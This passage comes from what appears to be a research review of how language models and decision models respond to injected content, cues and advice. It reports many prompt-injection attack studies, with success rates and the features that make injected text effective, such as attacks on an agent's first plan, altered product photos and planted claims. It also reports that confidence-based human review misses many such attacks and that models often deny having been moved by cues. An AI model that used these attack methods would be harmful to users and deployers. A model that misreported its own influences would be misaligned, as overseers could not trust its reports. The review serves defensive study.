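| 70% | 70% | 96% | 0.85 | 3.18 |

An adviser who is right half the time on a question with two possible answers provides no information, yet Gemma often abandoned answers in which it had considerable confidence.

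Above the switching point, the rate of switching fell steeply, which Kumaran and colleagues describe as an abrupt onset of resistance. But a constant shift in log-odds also produces an S-shaped curve, so the steep fall does not show that confident models discount advice.

GPT-4o also gave too much weight to opposing advice, but DeepSeek 7B did not follow the advice at all. The setting was also favorable to the adviser because the user's own message stated the adviser's accuracy, while injected content often comes from an unknown source. These results count against the strong version as a general rule, though a model might still discount contrary content from a source it has reason to distrust.

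### Planting the prior itself

A model's default depends on what it has already written as well as on its training. When Kumaran and colleagues left Gemma's first answer visible, opposing advice changed that answer in 39% of trials, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. The adviser's stated accuracy had a similar influence on switching in both conditions. Seeing its own answer apparently strengthened the model's prior without reducing the weight it gave the advice.

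They then asked the model which of two numbers is even, a question it normally always gets right, and inserted a wrong answer as if the model had given it. Averaged over the different kinds of advice, the model corrected the false answer 74.5% of the time and stood by it about a quarter of the time.

An attacker can do something similar to an agent by shaping its first plan. In *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that assess material such as résumés, loan applications and investment products, and revise their plans after each tool result. In each of 112 tasks, the material contained planted content, and the tools could supply evidence against it. With GPT-5.1, the first round of feedback corrected 46% of the plans that the content had turned toward the attacker's goal. The second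 round corrected 13% of those remaining, and the third 7%.

To test whether the decline arose only because the hardest cases remained after the first round, Zang and colleagues intervened in one round at a time and forced the attacker's direction to survive it. Intervening in the first round raised the final success rate by 29.9 percentage points, compared with 9.0 in the second and 3.8 in the third. The same content succeeded 43.5% of the time when the agent read it before planning, and 29.9% when it arrived after the third round.

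In another experiment, the researchers used the same planted content and first tool result, but wrote the agent's initial plan themselves. The log-odds in the table are calculated from the success rates.

| Initial plan | Attack success | Log-odds | Corrected in first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the attacker's goal | 6.0% | −2.75 | 89.5% |
| Neutral | 17.3% | −1.56 | 69.0% |
| Mildly in favor | 45.1% | −0.20 | 44.2% |
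| Strongly in favor | 37.4% | −0.52 | 52.0% |

Replacing an opposed plan with a mildly favorable one raised the log-odds of success by 2.55. The strongly favorable plan did worse than the mild one, possibly because it ignored the task's criteria, which made its bias easier to notice.

This design is close to a direct test of prior dominance because it sets the prior and holds the injected content fixed. It lacks only matching runs without the injected content, which would show where each plan leads on its own and therefore whether the content added the same amount to the log-odds every time. Without those runs, the success rates fit the weak and strong versions equally well.

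Early plans were hard to correct partly because the agent kept rereading them. When the researchers replaced the parts of the history that supported the attacker with neutral text, the attack's success rate fell from 43.5% to 27.2%. Evidence still affected the outcome. The success rate was 58.8% when the tools returned nothing against the attacker's claim and 18.3% when they returned everything relevant. When the agent had to search for itself, it did not reliably find the evidence that would have corrected it.

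Zang and colleagues turned these findings into an attack that targets the agent's first plan. Across six agent designs and five models, the agents reached the attacker's preferred decision 76.1% of the time, compared with 9.0% without planted content, so their default against the attacker was not much of an obstacle. The attack used up to 50 practice queries to the target agent, but a version that used only a substitute for practice still reached 72.0%.

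### Facts, safety training and position habits

A prior can be a fact the model has learned, a behavior from safety training, or a habit such as picking the first item on a list. Any of these can lead a model to give the same default output nearly 100% of the time, but injected content that overrides one kind of prior does not necessarily override the others.

Attacks can overcome even extreme position habits. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) presents PRAC, an attack on agents that shop by looking at screenshots. It alters a product photo to make the model concentrate its attention there, but the changes are so slight that shoppers would at most take it for a low-quality image. In a shop that displayed five products, the attack raised the target product's average selection rate across four open models from 20.7% to 83.7%.

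The model Kimi-VL almost always bought the first product when its prompt did not ask for reasoning. By default, it therefore chose the target close to 100% of the time when the target was in the first position and close to 0% of the time in the other four. With the altered photo, it chose the target in 98.9% of usable runs, averaged over all five positions. Even if it always chose the target in the first position, its average over the other four must have been about 98.6%.

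In the same setting, a visible instruction in the photo to choose the product had no effect on Kimi-VL, and the rate stayed at 20.0%. An experimenter who tried only the instruction might have concluded that the model's prior was too strong to overcome. PRAC may bypass the position habit instead of outweighing it, since a model that attends mainly to one photo hardly compares the products. PRAC also requires access to the internals of the model or a close relative, and the altered photos had little or no effect on two small commercial models. The position habit was weaker when the prompt asked the models to reason before acting.

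When an attack promoted a product, the product tended to reach a higher selection rate if its rate was already higher before the attack. The exception was Kimi-VL, where nearly every attack succeeded. Both versions of prior dominance predict this pattern, because a favored product starts closer to the point where the agent selects it. Telling the versions apart would require comparing the log-odds shifts of favored and rarely selected products.

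Brand preferences can also be weaker than they look. In Chu and Hou's study, the models unanimously chose the known skincare brand, but this reflected how they break ties. A slight advantage for an invented brand was usually enough to change their choice.

A document can contradict a learned fact more or less plausibly. In *ClashEval*, models resisted a document's false claim more when they were more confident in their own answer and when the claim's error was larger. A habit of taking the first item involves no belief that a claim could contradict, so there is no reason to expect a similar pattern there.

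Safety training may make an unwanted option less likely from the start, which lowers L₀, or it may teach the model to disregard certain kinds of text, which lowers c. The personas in the experiments by Bigelow and colleagues fit the first description. Training had suppressed some of them, but enough examples brought them back along the predicted curve. The formula also fitted a task in which the examples swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences, so it is not limited to behavior that safety training discourages.

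In *SIREN*, false claims were effective at promoting a business to Claude Sonnet 5, but commands had little effect. The model seems to have given little weight to commands in particular, perhaps because it recognized them as manipulation or because its training taught it to ignore instructions in web pages. A strong preference for other businesses is a less likely explanation, since it should have weakened the effect of the claims too.

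Measuring a model's default choice is not enough to predict how hard that choice will be to overturn. Even when the decision margin (the gap in probability between the default and the target) starts out the same, it might close easily if the default comes from a habit of choosing options in a certain position, but hardly at all if it comes from a well-known fact.

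## Whether a narrow margin predicts a successful attack

Injected content changes a model's choice only if it overcomes the margin by which the model prefers its default option to the target. If the content shifted every decision by about the same amount, attacks would succeed only on decisions with narrow margins. Developers could then identify their vulnerable decisions without running any attacks. Most of the evidence on this comes from decision models such as Jev.

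### Models that return only probabilities

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines a typed decision model as one that receives a text, a question and a set of described options, and returns a probability for each option in a single pass, without writing any text. Developers build these models into software, for example to route support tickets or to decide whether an agent may run a command. Jev, from TypeSafe AI, is the best known. Laya is an open model of the same kind, so researchers can retrain it and measure what changes.

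These models suit the question because researchers can read a shift directly from the probabilities, even when the choice stays the same. However, they are not chat models. Two of the studies below include an ordinary language model that only scores the listed options, and one includes a decision model with added reasoning. None tests a chat model that writes its own answers, so it is unknown whether the findings apply to chat models.

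### Margin and shift

The decision margin is the probability of the default option minus that of the target, before the attack. Suppose an agent gives the safe action 60%, the target 30% and a third action 10%, so the margin is 30 percentage points. Content that moves 10 points from the safe action to the target leaves them at 50% and 40%, so the safe action is still the most likely. Moving 16 points leaves them at 44% and 46%, and the choice changes to the target.

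*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves a general version of this for image classifiers. A decision can flip only if the combined change in the scores of the two options is at least as large as the margin between them. Success therefore depends on the size of the shift as well as the margin, and the margin is a good predictor only if the shifts are similar across decisions. If content shifts every decision by 1 in log-odds, it flips all those with a margin below 1 and no others. If it shifts half of the decisions by 10 and leaves the other half alone, it flips about half of them at almost any margin, so knowing the margin doesn't help predict which ones flip.

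Harmless changes to the input seem to cause small, similar shifts. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reworded inputs and predicted from the margins alone how many decisions would flip, assuming a small shift that was nearly the same for every item. The predictions matched the observed rates in each tenth of the decisions. An attacker, however, looks for content that causes an unusually large shift.

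### Jev's 510 cases

Wu and Lim built their 510 cases by combining 30 attacker goals with 17 user tasks. In each case, Jev reads the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and a tool output that contains a malicious request. It then chooses whether to finish the task, call the same tool again or call the attacker's tool.

In a repeat with five calls per case, the malicious request raised the probability of the attacker's tool by an average of 4.3 percentage points and lowered that of the safe action by 8.4 points. Roughly half of the safe action's loss therefore went to the third action. The margin between the safe action and the attacker's tool narrowed by almost 13 points on average, which was too little to change most choices.

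Wu and Lim then used a program to improve the attack. For each case, it tried 24 variants of the malicious request and kept a variant only if Jev's reported probability for the target rose by at least one percentage point. The highest probability it found for each case averaged 8.4%, up from 4.3%, and the probability rose by at least a point in 60% of cases. An attack counted as successful if Jev picked the target in at least three of five fresh calls, and successes rose only from nine cases (1.8%) to 18 (3.5%). In 488 cases, Jev did not pick the target in any of the five calls. Counting only Jev's choices would have missed most of the increase in probability, but the mean probability alone could suggest a broad weakness even though few decisions were close to changing.

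Jev reports probabilities in steps of one percentage point, so 0.01% and 0.4% both appear as zero, even though a rise from one to the other is a log-odds shift of 3.7. In most cases, the data are therefore too coarse to measure how strongly the content influenced the model.

The next table groups the cases by their margin before the search and by how much of the tool's output the attacker controlled. Each cell gives the number of wins after the search.

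| Margin | Malicious request inside a longer output | Output almost entirely malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 12 of 12 | 1 of 1 |
| More than 0.1 | 1 of 468 | 4 of 29 |

A narrow margin appears to be an excellent predictor of a successful attack, but Wu and Lim call this analysis exploratory, and there are good reasons to discount it. The attack succeeded in all 16 cases with the narrowest margins, and all 18 successes were among the 33 narrowest.

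They measured the margin with the original malicious request already in the tool's output, so it is not the margin of the default choice. That request alone had already succeeded in nine of the 18 wins, and at least eight of those nine were among the 13 cases with a margin of 0.1 or less. For these, the table shows only that an attack that had worked continued to work. Only four or five of the narrow cases were new wins. A developer who wants to forecast attacks needs the margin on clean input, and this analysis doesn't test how well that margin predicts success.

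One attacker goal, having the agent dispatch emergency services, also accounts for 14 of the 18 successful attacks. It succeeded in 14 of its 17 cases, while the other 29 goals together succeeded in four of 493. Knowing the goal would have predicted success almost as well as knowing the margin. The goal and the margin may be connected, since Jev may treat a request for emergency help as more plausible than most of the others, but one goal is too few to tell.

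The second column of the table has a similar problem, because its 30 cases all combine the same user task with the 30 goals. In its five wins, the malicious request made up 85 to 91% of the tool's output, and the search raised the target's probability by as much as 38 points, overcoming margins of up to 0.47. Controlling most of the text may well let an attacker shift the probability further, but the result could also reflect something peculiar to that task.

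### Firm decisions under stronger attacks

The low success rates are specific to these 510 cases and this search, and other attacks on Jev have succeeded far more often. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran twelve kinds of attack on 862 questions and flipped 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions. Direct commands to ignore the task flipped 92.0%. Repeating the unchanged questions produced wrong answers only 0.17% of the time, so chance explains almost none of these flips.

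An attack's success also depends on the task. In *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), one known type of injection succeeded in 96.5% of attempts when Jev was routing support requests, while another type never succeeded when Jev was handling subscription cancellations. The researchers suggest, only as a possible explanation, that Jev may keep its original decision when other information in the input conflicts with the injected content. That would resemble prior dominance. The attack that failed on Jev in the cancellation task succeeded every time on NanoJev, a related model, in the same task.

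In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) measured each model's confidence before adding any content, which makes their study a better test of the default. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and targeted the model's most probable wrong option. A second model wrote short background passages with no commands, and the search tested up to 64 versions per question. The table gives the share of questions on which at least one version succeeded. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

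| Model | Correct option began at 90% or more | Correct option began below 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 45.5% of 290 | 83% of 218 |
| OpenSourceJev | 67.3% of 217 | 83% of 111 |
| Von | 59.7% of 144 | 84% of 184 |
| Plain Qwen scorer | 59.3% of 231 | 89% of 54 |

The attack overturned firm decisions less often than narrow ones in all four models, so the clean probability helps predict whether an attack will succeed. A high clean probability gives limited protection, though, since the attack still overturned about half of Jev's firm decisions and more than half of the other models'. In 36% of Jev's firm decisions, the attack raised the wrong option's probability from at most 10% to at least 70%, a log-odds shift of at least 3.0.

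These rates can't show whether the same text has less effect on a firm decision. The search stopped once it had a convincing success and otherwise went on, so decisions that were harder to change received more attempts. The plain scorer in the last row is Qwen3-1.7B, a small ordinary language model. The researchers read its probabilities for the numbered options directly. Its results resemble those of the decision models, which suggests that the pattern is not confined to models built for decisions.

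Some of the changed answers may have been reasonable. Human annotators judged that 92% of a sample of successful texts fitted naturally and left the correct answer unchanged. But when Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) reran the attack on other questions in *Same Facts, Different Decision*, 99 of the 125 successful attacks added new facts.

Their own attack used only comments that argued about facts already in the text and were labeled as coming from outsiders. It changed 75 of 216 correct decisions by Jev (34.7%) and between 47% and 67% of those by five other models. Without the comments, Jev had answered at least 71 of the 75 questions correctly in four or more of five repeats, so the attack did not only change answers that were already unstable. These stable answers may still have had narrow margins, because Jev returns its most probable option even when the lead is small.

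The comments changed 66% of Jev's judgments about long stories, but only 22% of its yes-or-no answers about a passage and 19% of its ratings of film reviews. Wang and colleagues argue that the story judgments changed more often because broad judgments leave more room for interpretation. The margins may also have been narrower on the story judgments, which would produce the same result.

### Laya before and after further training

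Khan and Akhil P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, looked for a link between margin and attack success in Laya. They attacked several versions of the model on 566 synthetic items with three to twelve options each. The two relevant versions are the released model and one they had trained further on 2,818 examples, 109 of which contained a planted sentence meant to steer the answer.

For each item that a model answered correctly without an attack, researchers recorded the model's clean confidence, the probability it gave to its chosen option. They then measured how often injected sentences made the model choose the attacker's option. These sentences included new commands, imitations of a model's reply and claims that someone had confirmed the answer. The figures for the middle half are approximations derived from the overall averages.

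| Clean confidence | Released Laya | Further-trained Laya |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 86% | 45% |
| Middle half | 54% | 32% |
| Highest quarter | 48% | 39% |

Attacks on the released model were clearly more successful on the quarter of items where it was least confident, but confidence made little difference across the rest. They still succeeded on almost half of the items where it was most confident. Attacks on the further-trained model succeeded more often on its most confident quarter of items than on the middle half.

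Khan and Akhil P use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to summarize the relationship. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen item that resisted an attack had higher clean confidence than a randomly chosen item that did not. A value of 1 means that confidence separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance. The median over the attacks was 0.73 for the released model and 0.51 for the further-trained one. Before the experiment, Khan and Akhil P had predicted values between 0.65 and 0.85 for the new commands, and they scored that prediction as failed.

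Clean confidence is a rough substitute for the decision margin, which may have weakened the result. A model that gives its choice 60% could give the target 40% or 1%, so the same confidence can go with very different margins. Combining different kinds of items could also hide a real relationship. For the further-trained model, the average success rate was 52% on texts in other languages but 13% on a set with twelve unfamiliar options. A model may well be less confident when choosing among twelve options, so that set could combine low confidence with low success and mask a link between low confidence and high success within each set.

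### What does the work in an injected sentence

The size of the shift depends heavily on what the injected text says. Khan and Akhil P tested the parts of an injection separately by adding one short text at a time. The table gives, for each text, the percentage of items the model initially answered correctly on which it then switched to the attacker's option.

| Added text | Released Laya | Further-trained Laya |
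|---|---|---|
| Word unrelated to any option | 2 | 0 |
| Command that names no option | 5 | 2 |
| Option's name alone | 22 | 7 |
| Option's written description alone | 25 | 17 |
| Statement that the option is wrong | 32 | 3 |
| Harmless mention of the option | 40 | 14 |
| Best of five commands naming the option | 66 | 37 |

Commands that didn't name an option had almost no effect, while a harmless mention of an option's name worked on 40% of items in the released model. Even telling that model an option was wrong often led it to choose that option. It seems to match words in the text to option names with little regard for the sentence's meaning. The further-trained model mostly handled the negation correctly, and the name had to be part of a command or a claim for the attack to work.

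Repeating a sentence made it less effective. In the released model, one copy of an imitation reply won on 51% of items and eight copies won on 44%. In the further-trained model, the rate fell from 30% to 18%. The sentence also won more often in that model when it came at the end of the text (30% of items) than at the start (12%).

Other decision models also respond strongly to names and claims. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) found that open models tend to follow an option's name even when its written definition differs. In *JevBreak* (2026), a statement that the decision had already been made succeeded up to 57 times as often as an explicit command. Wu and Lim found that telling Jev to ignore earlier instructions weakened their attack.

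Whether a decision with a given margin changes may therefore depend on which attack sentence is used. When Khan and Akhil P counted an item as lost if any of 34 attacks worked on it, the released model lost 94% of its correct answers and the further-trained model lost 87%. So few items were left that the attacks must have changed at least three quarters of the released model's most confident answers.

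### Confident wrong answers

Successful attacks often make the target option much more probable than the default choice. When attacks using new commands succeeded in Laya, the target's median probability was 85% in the released model and 97% in the further-trained one. The target had started below 50% because the model had originally chosen the correct option. In the further-trained model, half of the successful attacks therefore raised the target's log-odds by about 3.5 or more, which can outweigh differences in margin.

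Many developers send low-confidence decisions to a person for review, which works poorly if wrong answers look confident. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *One Word Opens the Gate*, tested models that decide whether to allow or block a message. On one task, the share of correct blocking decisions that an attack reversed fell from 55% to 0% as the clean margin (the distance from the 50% line before the attack) widened. The clean margin therefore helped predict which decisions would be reversed, but a developer sees only the attacked input. Across all tasks, the 1,410 reversed decisions were on average as far from the 50% line after the attack (0.151) as before it (0.149). Sending about 10% of the traffic for review only lowered the share of harmful messages that got through from 60% to 54%.

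Jev's results are similar. Hu, Zhang and colleagues attacked correct decisions that had a confidence of at least 0.8. Afterwards, 59% of the answers still cleared that threshold, and nearly a quarter of those were wrong. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a confidence check caught 48 of the 75 successful attacks but would also have flagged 26% of the correct ordinary decisions for review. Their search stopped once the wrong answer had a modest lead, which probably made the successful attacks easier to catch. When they repeated the attack against the check, it still succeeded on 13 of 60 decisions, compared with 21 without the check.

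Measuring how far a model's probabilities shift can be more informative than measuring its confidence. Khan and Akhil P deleted the options' names from a text and recorded how far the further-trained model's probabilities moved. For the new sentence attacks, this separated successful attacks from clean inputs with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.69 for low confidence. It did no better than chance against attacks that alter individual characters.

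### What the margins imply about prior dominance

The Jev cases and the results of Xu and colleagues fit both the weak and the strong versions of prior dominance, so they are not evidence that a firm preference makes a model give less weight to contrary content.

The results for the further-trained Laya fit neither version well. If the injected sentences had pushed every item about equally, the less confident answers should have changed clearly more often. If firm preferences had also weakened the push, the difference should have been even larger. The AUROC of 0.51 instead suggests that the shift varied widely for reasons unrelated to the model's confidence, such as whether it treated a sentence as a claim about the answer. The rough measure of margin and the mixture of items could have hidden an effect, but they don't support the strong version.

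The Jev and Laya results suggest that a wide margin protects a decision mainly against content that has a weak and roughly equal effect on every item. It gives much less protection when the attacker can try many texts, or when a small edit causes a large shift. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, a single typo changed a decision that had a probability of 99.99%.

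## Mirrored cues that push the same choice both ways

The mirrored-cue audit by Blandfort and colleagues is the broadest direct test of whether a model is easier to push toward its default or away from it.

### Three benchmarks and seven cues

In the moral triage benchmark, a model chooses which of two groups to save from death, such as eight men or nine women. The five pairs of groups differ in age, gender, handedness, nationality or wealth. Each group has one to ten members, and the models answered every combination of sizes eight times.

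In BBQ, a test of social bias, the model reads about a scene and must say which of two people fits a description, such as being forgetful, when the text doesn't give the answer. The sensible answer is "unknown", but Blandfort and colleagues removed that option, so the models had to choose between a young and an old person or between a person with a high income and one with a low income. The study also used 358 everyday conflicts from DailyDilemmas, in which each option represents a value such as honesty or loyalty. There the cue names a value, and the model has to infer which option that value favors.

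The seven cues are short. One cites a survey in which people preferred the target. In three others, the user states a preference for the target, mentions hearing that people tend to prefer it, or says that choosing it would make the user happy. The virtue appeal says that a helpful assistant would choose the target. The role-play cue assigns the model a matching identity, such as that of a poor person. The last cue gives three worked examples in which the answer is always the target.

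These cues are ordinary influences, and many are not hostile. Users may want their preferences to count, and role-play goes in the system prompt, which the developer normally controls. Surveys, hearsay and examples are closer to injected content, because they could come from a document that the model reads. Nobody tuned the wording to work on these models, so a determined attacker might shift their choices much further.

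The audit covered GPT-5.2, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 Fast, each with and without reasoning. The BBQ tests excluded Grok with reasoning because of a fault in the provider's software.

### Measuring the difference between directions

Blandfort and colleagues call the log-odds shift toward a cue's target "steerability". They write s(A) for the shift from the cue toward A and s(B) for the shift from the cue toward B, and compare the two:

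asymmetry = s(B) − s(A)

An asymmetry of zero means the two cues work equally well, and a positive one means the model is easier to push toward B. Its sign can depend on the scale used to measure the shifts. Without a cue, DeepSeek saved the young group 77% of the time. When the user stated a preference for young people, the rate rose to 97%, and when the user preferred old people, it fell to 45%. DeepSeek seems easier to push away from its default in percentage points (33 points against 20), but it is easier to push toward its default in log-odds (2.22 against 1.44).

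The asymmetry can also be written another way. If L₀, L_A and L_B are the log-odds of choosing B without a cue, with the cue toward A and with the cue toward B, then

asymmetry = L_A + L_B − 2L₀

The asymmetry is twice the average movement toward B across the two cues. A large asymmetry can therefore mean that a cue persuades better in one direction, or that adding either cue moves the model toward B. The second happened with GPT-5.2 without reasoning, which saved the rich group 15% of the time by default. Worked examples that favored the rich raised this to 48%, but examples that favored the poor also raised it to 40%. The asymmetry is 2.97, although reversing the examples changed the rate by only 8 points.

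Text that favors neither option can have a similar effect. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 favored the poor by about 11 points less when the prompt ended with an incorrect sum. It also chose the larger group more often, so the sum may have shifted its priority from helping the disadvantaged toward saving more people.

### Results on the three benchmarks

The table gives the average shift in percentage points, ignoring direction, and the average drift when the researchers reran the cue-free prompts. The next column shows how many conditions with a neutral default (one not significantly different from 50%) had a significant asymmetry. A condition is one combination of model setting, cue, and pair of groups or value. The last column gives the correlation between the default and the asymmetry.

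| Benchmark | Average shift | Drift without cues | Asymmetric at a neutral default | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral triage | 15.0 | 1.1 | 44.4% of 135 | +.26 |
| BBQ | 17.7 | 1.7 | 39.3% of 28 | −.37 |
| DailyDilemmas | 12.3 | 2.5 | 8.8% of 147 | −.36 |

The shifts are far too large to be random variation, and most depended on what the cues meant. In further triage tests with three of the models, Blandfort and colleagues replaced the cues with irrelevant sentences about the same groups, such as their taste in music. The relevant cues had more than twice the effect of the irrelevant sentences, except on Llama without reasoning. An irrelevant survey moved that model by 2.94 in log-odds, compared with 1.63 for the relevant one.

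### Asymmetry at a neutral default

A model with a 50% default has equal room to move either way and no overall preference that could outweigh a cue, so neither saturation nor prior dominance predicts an asymmetry. Yet about 40% of such conditions on triage and BBQ showed one. For example, Grok without reasoning saved men and women about equally often by default. Telling it that it was male changed nothing, but telling it that it was female made it save the women 99% of the time.

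The evidence is strongest for triage, where 43% of neutral conditions still showed an asymmetry after correction for the number of tests. On BBQ, the correction reduced the share to 29%, or eight of only 28 conditions. On DailyDilemmas, the share was 8.8% before correction, not far above the 5% expected by chance, and 3.4% after.

A neutral rate on triage can hide firm individual choices, because it pools comparisons between groups of different sizes. A model that always saves the larger group will choose men in about half of the comparisons and women in the rest. GPT-5.2 nearly did this, choosing the larger group more than 95% of the time on every pair except rich and poor. Its default was neutral for gender as a whole but close to 0% or 100% on most individual questions. A log-odds shift in the pooled rate can therefore differ greatly from the shift in any one decision. The pooling doesn't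 explain the asymmetry, though, because every comparison also appears with the sizes swapped, so the firm choices balance out.

### How well the default predicts the asymmetry

Blandfort and colleagues also tested whether stronger defaults go with larger asymmetries, regardless of direction. Across 1,498 conditions from all three benchmarks, the default's distance from 50% explained 16.5% of the variance in the size of the asymmetry. Within single benchmarks, it explained 7 to 12%. Accounting for differences between model settings, cues, and groups or values raised the share explained across all three benchmarks to 43%.

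The default can still matter even though it explains a low share of the variance. In the pooled fit, the asymmetry is about 1.1 larger at a default of 90% than at 50%, which is as large as the average effect of a cue on triage. Part of this difference may be noise, since log-odds fluctuate more near 0% and 100%.

The direction of the asymmetry is harder to predict. Models were easier to push toward their default on triage and away from it on BBQ and DailyDilemmas, and the pooled correlation is only −.05. If saturation alone explained the asymmetry, the log-odds shifts would be about equal in both directions on every benchmark. If models generally gave less weight to content that contradicts their preference, all three correlations would be positive. The negative correlations call for some caution, because chance errors in the measured default can produce them on their own.

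A further problem with the DailyDilemmas figure is that another analysis in the same paper found almost no relationship there (r = .07, p = .11). The two analyses may disagree because they included different conditions. DailyDilemmas contributed 700 conditions to the pooled fit, which matches ten values, ten model settings and seven cues, so that fit seems to include dishonesty. Most models chose this value 0% of the time, and Blandfort and colleagues left it out of their other DailyDilemmas results. Cues can only raise a rate of 0%, so an option like this will always look easier to push away from its default, and the −.36 may partly reflect saturation. The analysis that found no relationship appears to leave out both dishonesty and the neutral defaults.

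### Why the direction may change between benchmarks

The groups themselves may explain the triage results. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models saved the second group, averaged over all models and cues. The last column gives the average asymmetry and the group it favors.

| First / second group | No cue | Cue toward first | Cue toward second | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
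| Young / old | 33 | 17 | 51 | 0.50, young |
| Male / female | 53 | 49 | 64 | 0.62, female |
| Left-handed / right-handed | 50 | 33 | 60 | 0.45, left-handed |
| American / Nigerian | 56 | 45 | 66 | 0.21, Nigerian |
| Poor / rich | 25 | 15 | 37 | 1.18, poor |

In four of the five pairs, the models were easier to push toward the group that someone concerned about discrimination would favor. The exception was age, where they were easier to push toward younger people, and models that explained their choices often cited the years of life that young people have left. In the two pairs where the models had a clear default, age and wealth, they were easier to push toward the group they already favored.

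On BBQ, the same concern would work against the default. When asked which person fit an unflattering description, the models chose the low-income person 68% of the time without a cue. A cue toward the high-income person lowered this to 49%, while a cue toward the low-income person raised it only to 71%. These averages give log-odds shifts of 0.79 away from the stereotype and 0.14 toward it. For flattering descriptions, the models chose the low-income person 42% of the time without a cue. Cues toward that person, which again pushed away from the stereotype, worked somewhat better than cues toward the high-income person. On the age questions, cues in the two directions had nearly equal effects.

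Models may therefore follow a cue more readily when it favors an answer they treat as fairer, whether or not that answer is their default. This tendency would explain the change of sign between triage and BBQ, though no experiment in the audit isolates it. It wouldn't explain a negative correlation on DailyDilemmas, which doesn't compare groups of people. It also gives little reason to expect the same asymmetries in choices between running shoes or weather tools, where fairness seldom comes up.

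### Backfires in each direction

Of the 475 cues that had a significant effect on triage, 84 backfired. When the model had a clear preference, cues against it backfired in 43 of 165 cases (26.1%) and cues toward it in 24 of 183 (13.1%). When the default was neutral, 17 of 127 cues backfired (13.4%). Trying to moderate a model's preference can therefore make it more extreme. The same models and groups recur across cases, so the cases are not independent, and the gap between 26% and 13% is less certain than the counts suggest.

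GPT-5.2 produced 35 of the 84 backfires on triage and, the published rates imply, 35 of the 41 on BBQ. When it answered without reasoning, about three quarters of its significant shifts on each benchmark went against the cue. DeepSeek almost never backfired.

In the clearest case, GPT-5.2 without reasoning saved the young group 57% of the time by default, but 70% of the time when the user expressed a preference for old people. Blandfort and colleagues reworded the user's sentence in ten ways, for example with typos or in capitals, and the rate exceeded the default every time, ranging from 63% to 78%, so the original wording was not responsible for the effect.

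The kind of cue that backfires differs between benchmarks. Among significant effects on triage, surveys backfired 31% of the time and role-play 5%. On BBQ, surveys backfired 2% of the time and role-play 28%. On DailyDilemmas, only one condition showed a significant backfire. Its cues name an abstract value instead of one of the options, which may give the model less to react against.

Blandfort and colleagues also tried three more realistic scenarios on GPT-5.2 without reasoning. In one, the model chose which queue of visa applicants to process first. By default, it picked applicants affiliated with a Christian parish over those affiliated with an Islamic center 89% of the time. Adding a note that the office had usually prioritized the parish reduced this to 11%. The mirrored note, that the office had usually prioritized the Islamic center, raised it to 98%. Both notes backfired, and the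 one favoring the default choice backfired more strongly, with a log-odds shift of −4.18 compared with −1.80. This is the reverse of the average pattern on triage.

In a wildfire scenario, the model chose which of two areas to evacuate first. By default, it chose the public housing area 86% of the time. A survey favoring that area lowered the rate to 67%, and a survey favoring the wealthier area lowered it to 52%. Both surveys moved the model away from its default, so only the survey favoring public housing backfired.

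### The effect of reasoning

An earlier version of the audit, *Moral Preferences of LLMs Under Directed Contextual Influence*, covered only triage and concluded that reasoning makes models less sensitive to cues on average. On that benchmark, reasoning reduced the average effect for four of the five model families. It also cut the share of significant effects that backfired from about 24% to 9%.

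The conclusion didn't hold on BBQ, where reasoning increased the average effect in three of the four families tested. For DeepSeek, the average rose from 1.00 to 1.84 in log-odds. The type of cue explains much of the difference. On both benchmarks, reasoning more than tripled the effect of the worked examples. It reduced the effect of social pressure (user preferences, emotional appeals and role-play) by 65% on triage but by much less on BBQ.

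The models' written reasoning suggests why. Models often took the examples as evidence of a hidden rule they were supposed to follow, and some looked for a justification afterward. They were more likely to dismiss social pressure as irrelevant to a moral choice. An attacker may therefore have more success with fabricated examples than with pleading when the target model reasons.

When a cue backfired in triage, the model often gave arguments about fairness or discrimination. For instance, some models chose the smaller group of Nigerians to avoid seeming to favor Americans. This resembles a reaction against pressure, but the cue may also have incidentally prompted the model to apply a fairness principle.

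The researchers classified 196 of DeepSeek's answers on BBQ as backfires, and the main stated reason was discrimination or resistance to influence in only about 5% of them. These answers are weak evidence about any kind of backfire, because none of DeepSeek's significant shifts on BBQ with reasoning on went against the cue. Many of the 196 may be answers that it would have given without the cue.

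### Whether models know that a cue moved them

In a follow-up, Blandfort and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, both without reasoning, whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence their choice and whether it had done so. In 78% of the 5,200 answers from conditions where the cue had significantly backfired, the model identified the cue but reported that it had made no difference, while in 22% it reported an effect.

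The 78% figure mostly reflects GPT-5.2, which gave all but 100 of the answers. DeepSeek gave the other 100 and reported an effect in 92 of them. Many of GPT-5.2's denials may also be true, because the count includes every answer in a condition where the overall rate shifted, and a cue that lowers a rate from 60% to 50% leaves most individual answers unchanged. The denials conflict with the overall shift in the model's choices, but they don't show how often it was wrong about a particular answer.

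GPT-5.2 recognized the cue in nearly every case, whether it had followed the cue or moved the other way, so recognition alone can't determine which cues backfire. But the question prompted the model to look for an influence, so it may not have noticed every cue when it first chose.

### Pushes toward cooperation and competition

*Beyond Vibe Decision Theory*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, studies whether models cooperate with other players in strategic games when a game's framing conflicts with explicit strategic advice. Influence toward cooperation in competitive settings shifted the cooperation rate by up to 34%, but influence toward competition in cooperative settings shifted it by no more than 2%.

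The apparent strong resistance to competitive manipulation could be due to either the direction of the push or the setting, because both change here, unlike in a mirrored pair. If the settings shape the defaults as their names suggest, both pushes go against the default, so the result doesn't compare pushing with the default to pushing against it. The figures are also maxima, so every shift toward competition was small, at 2% or less. Many of the shifts toward cooperation could have been small too, despite the 34% maximum.

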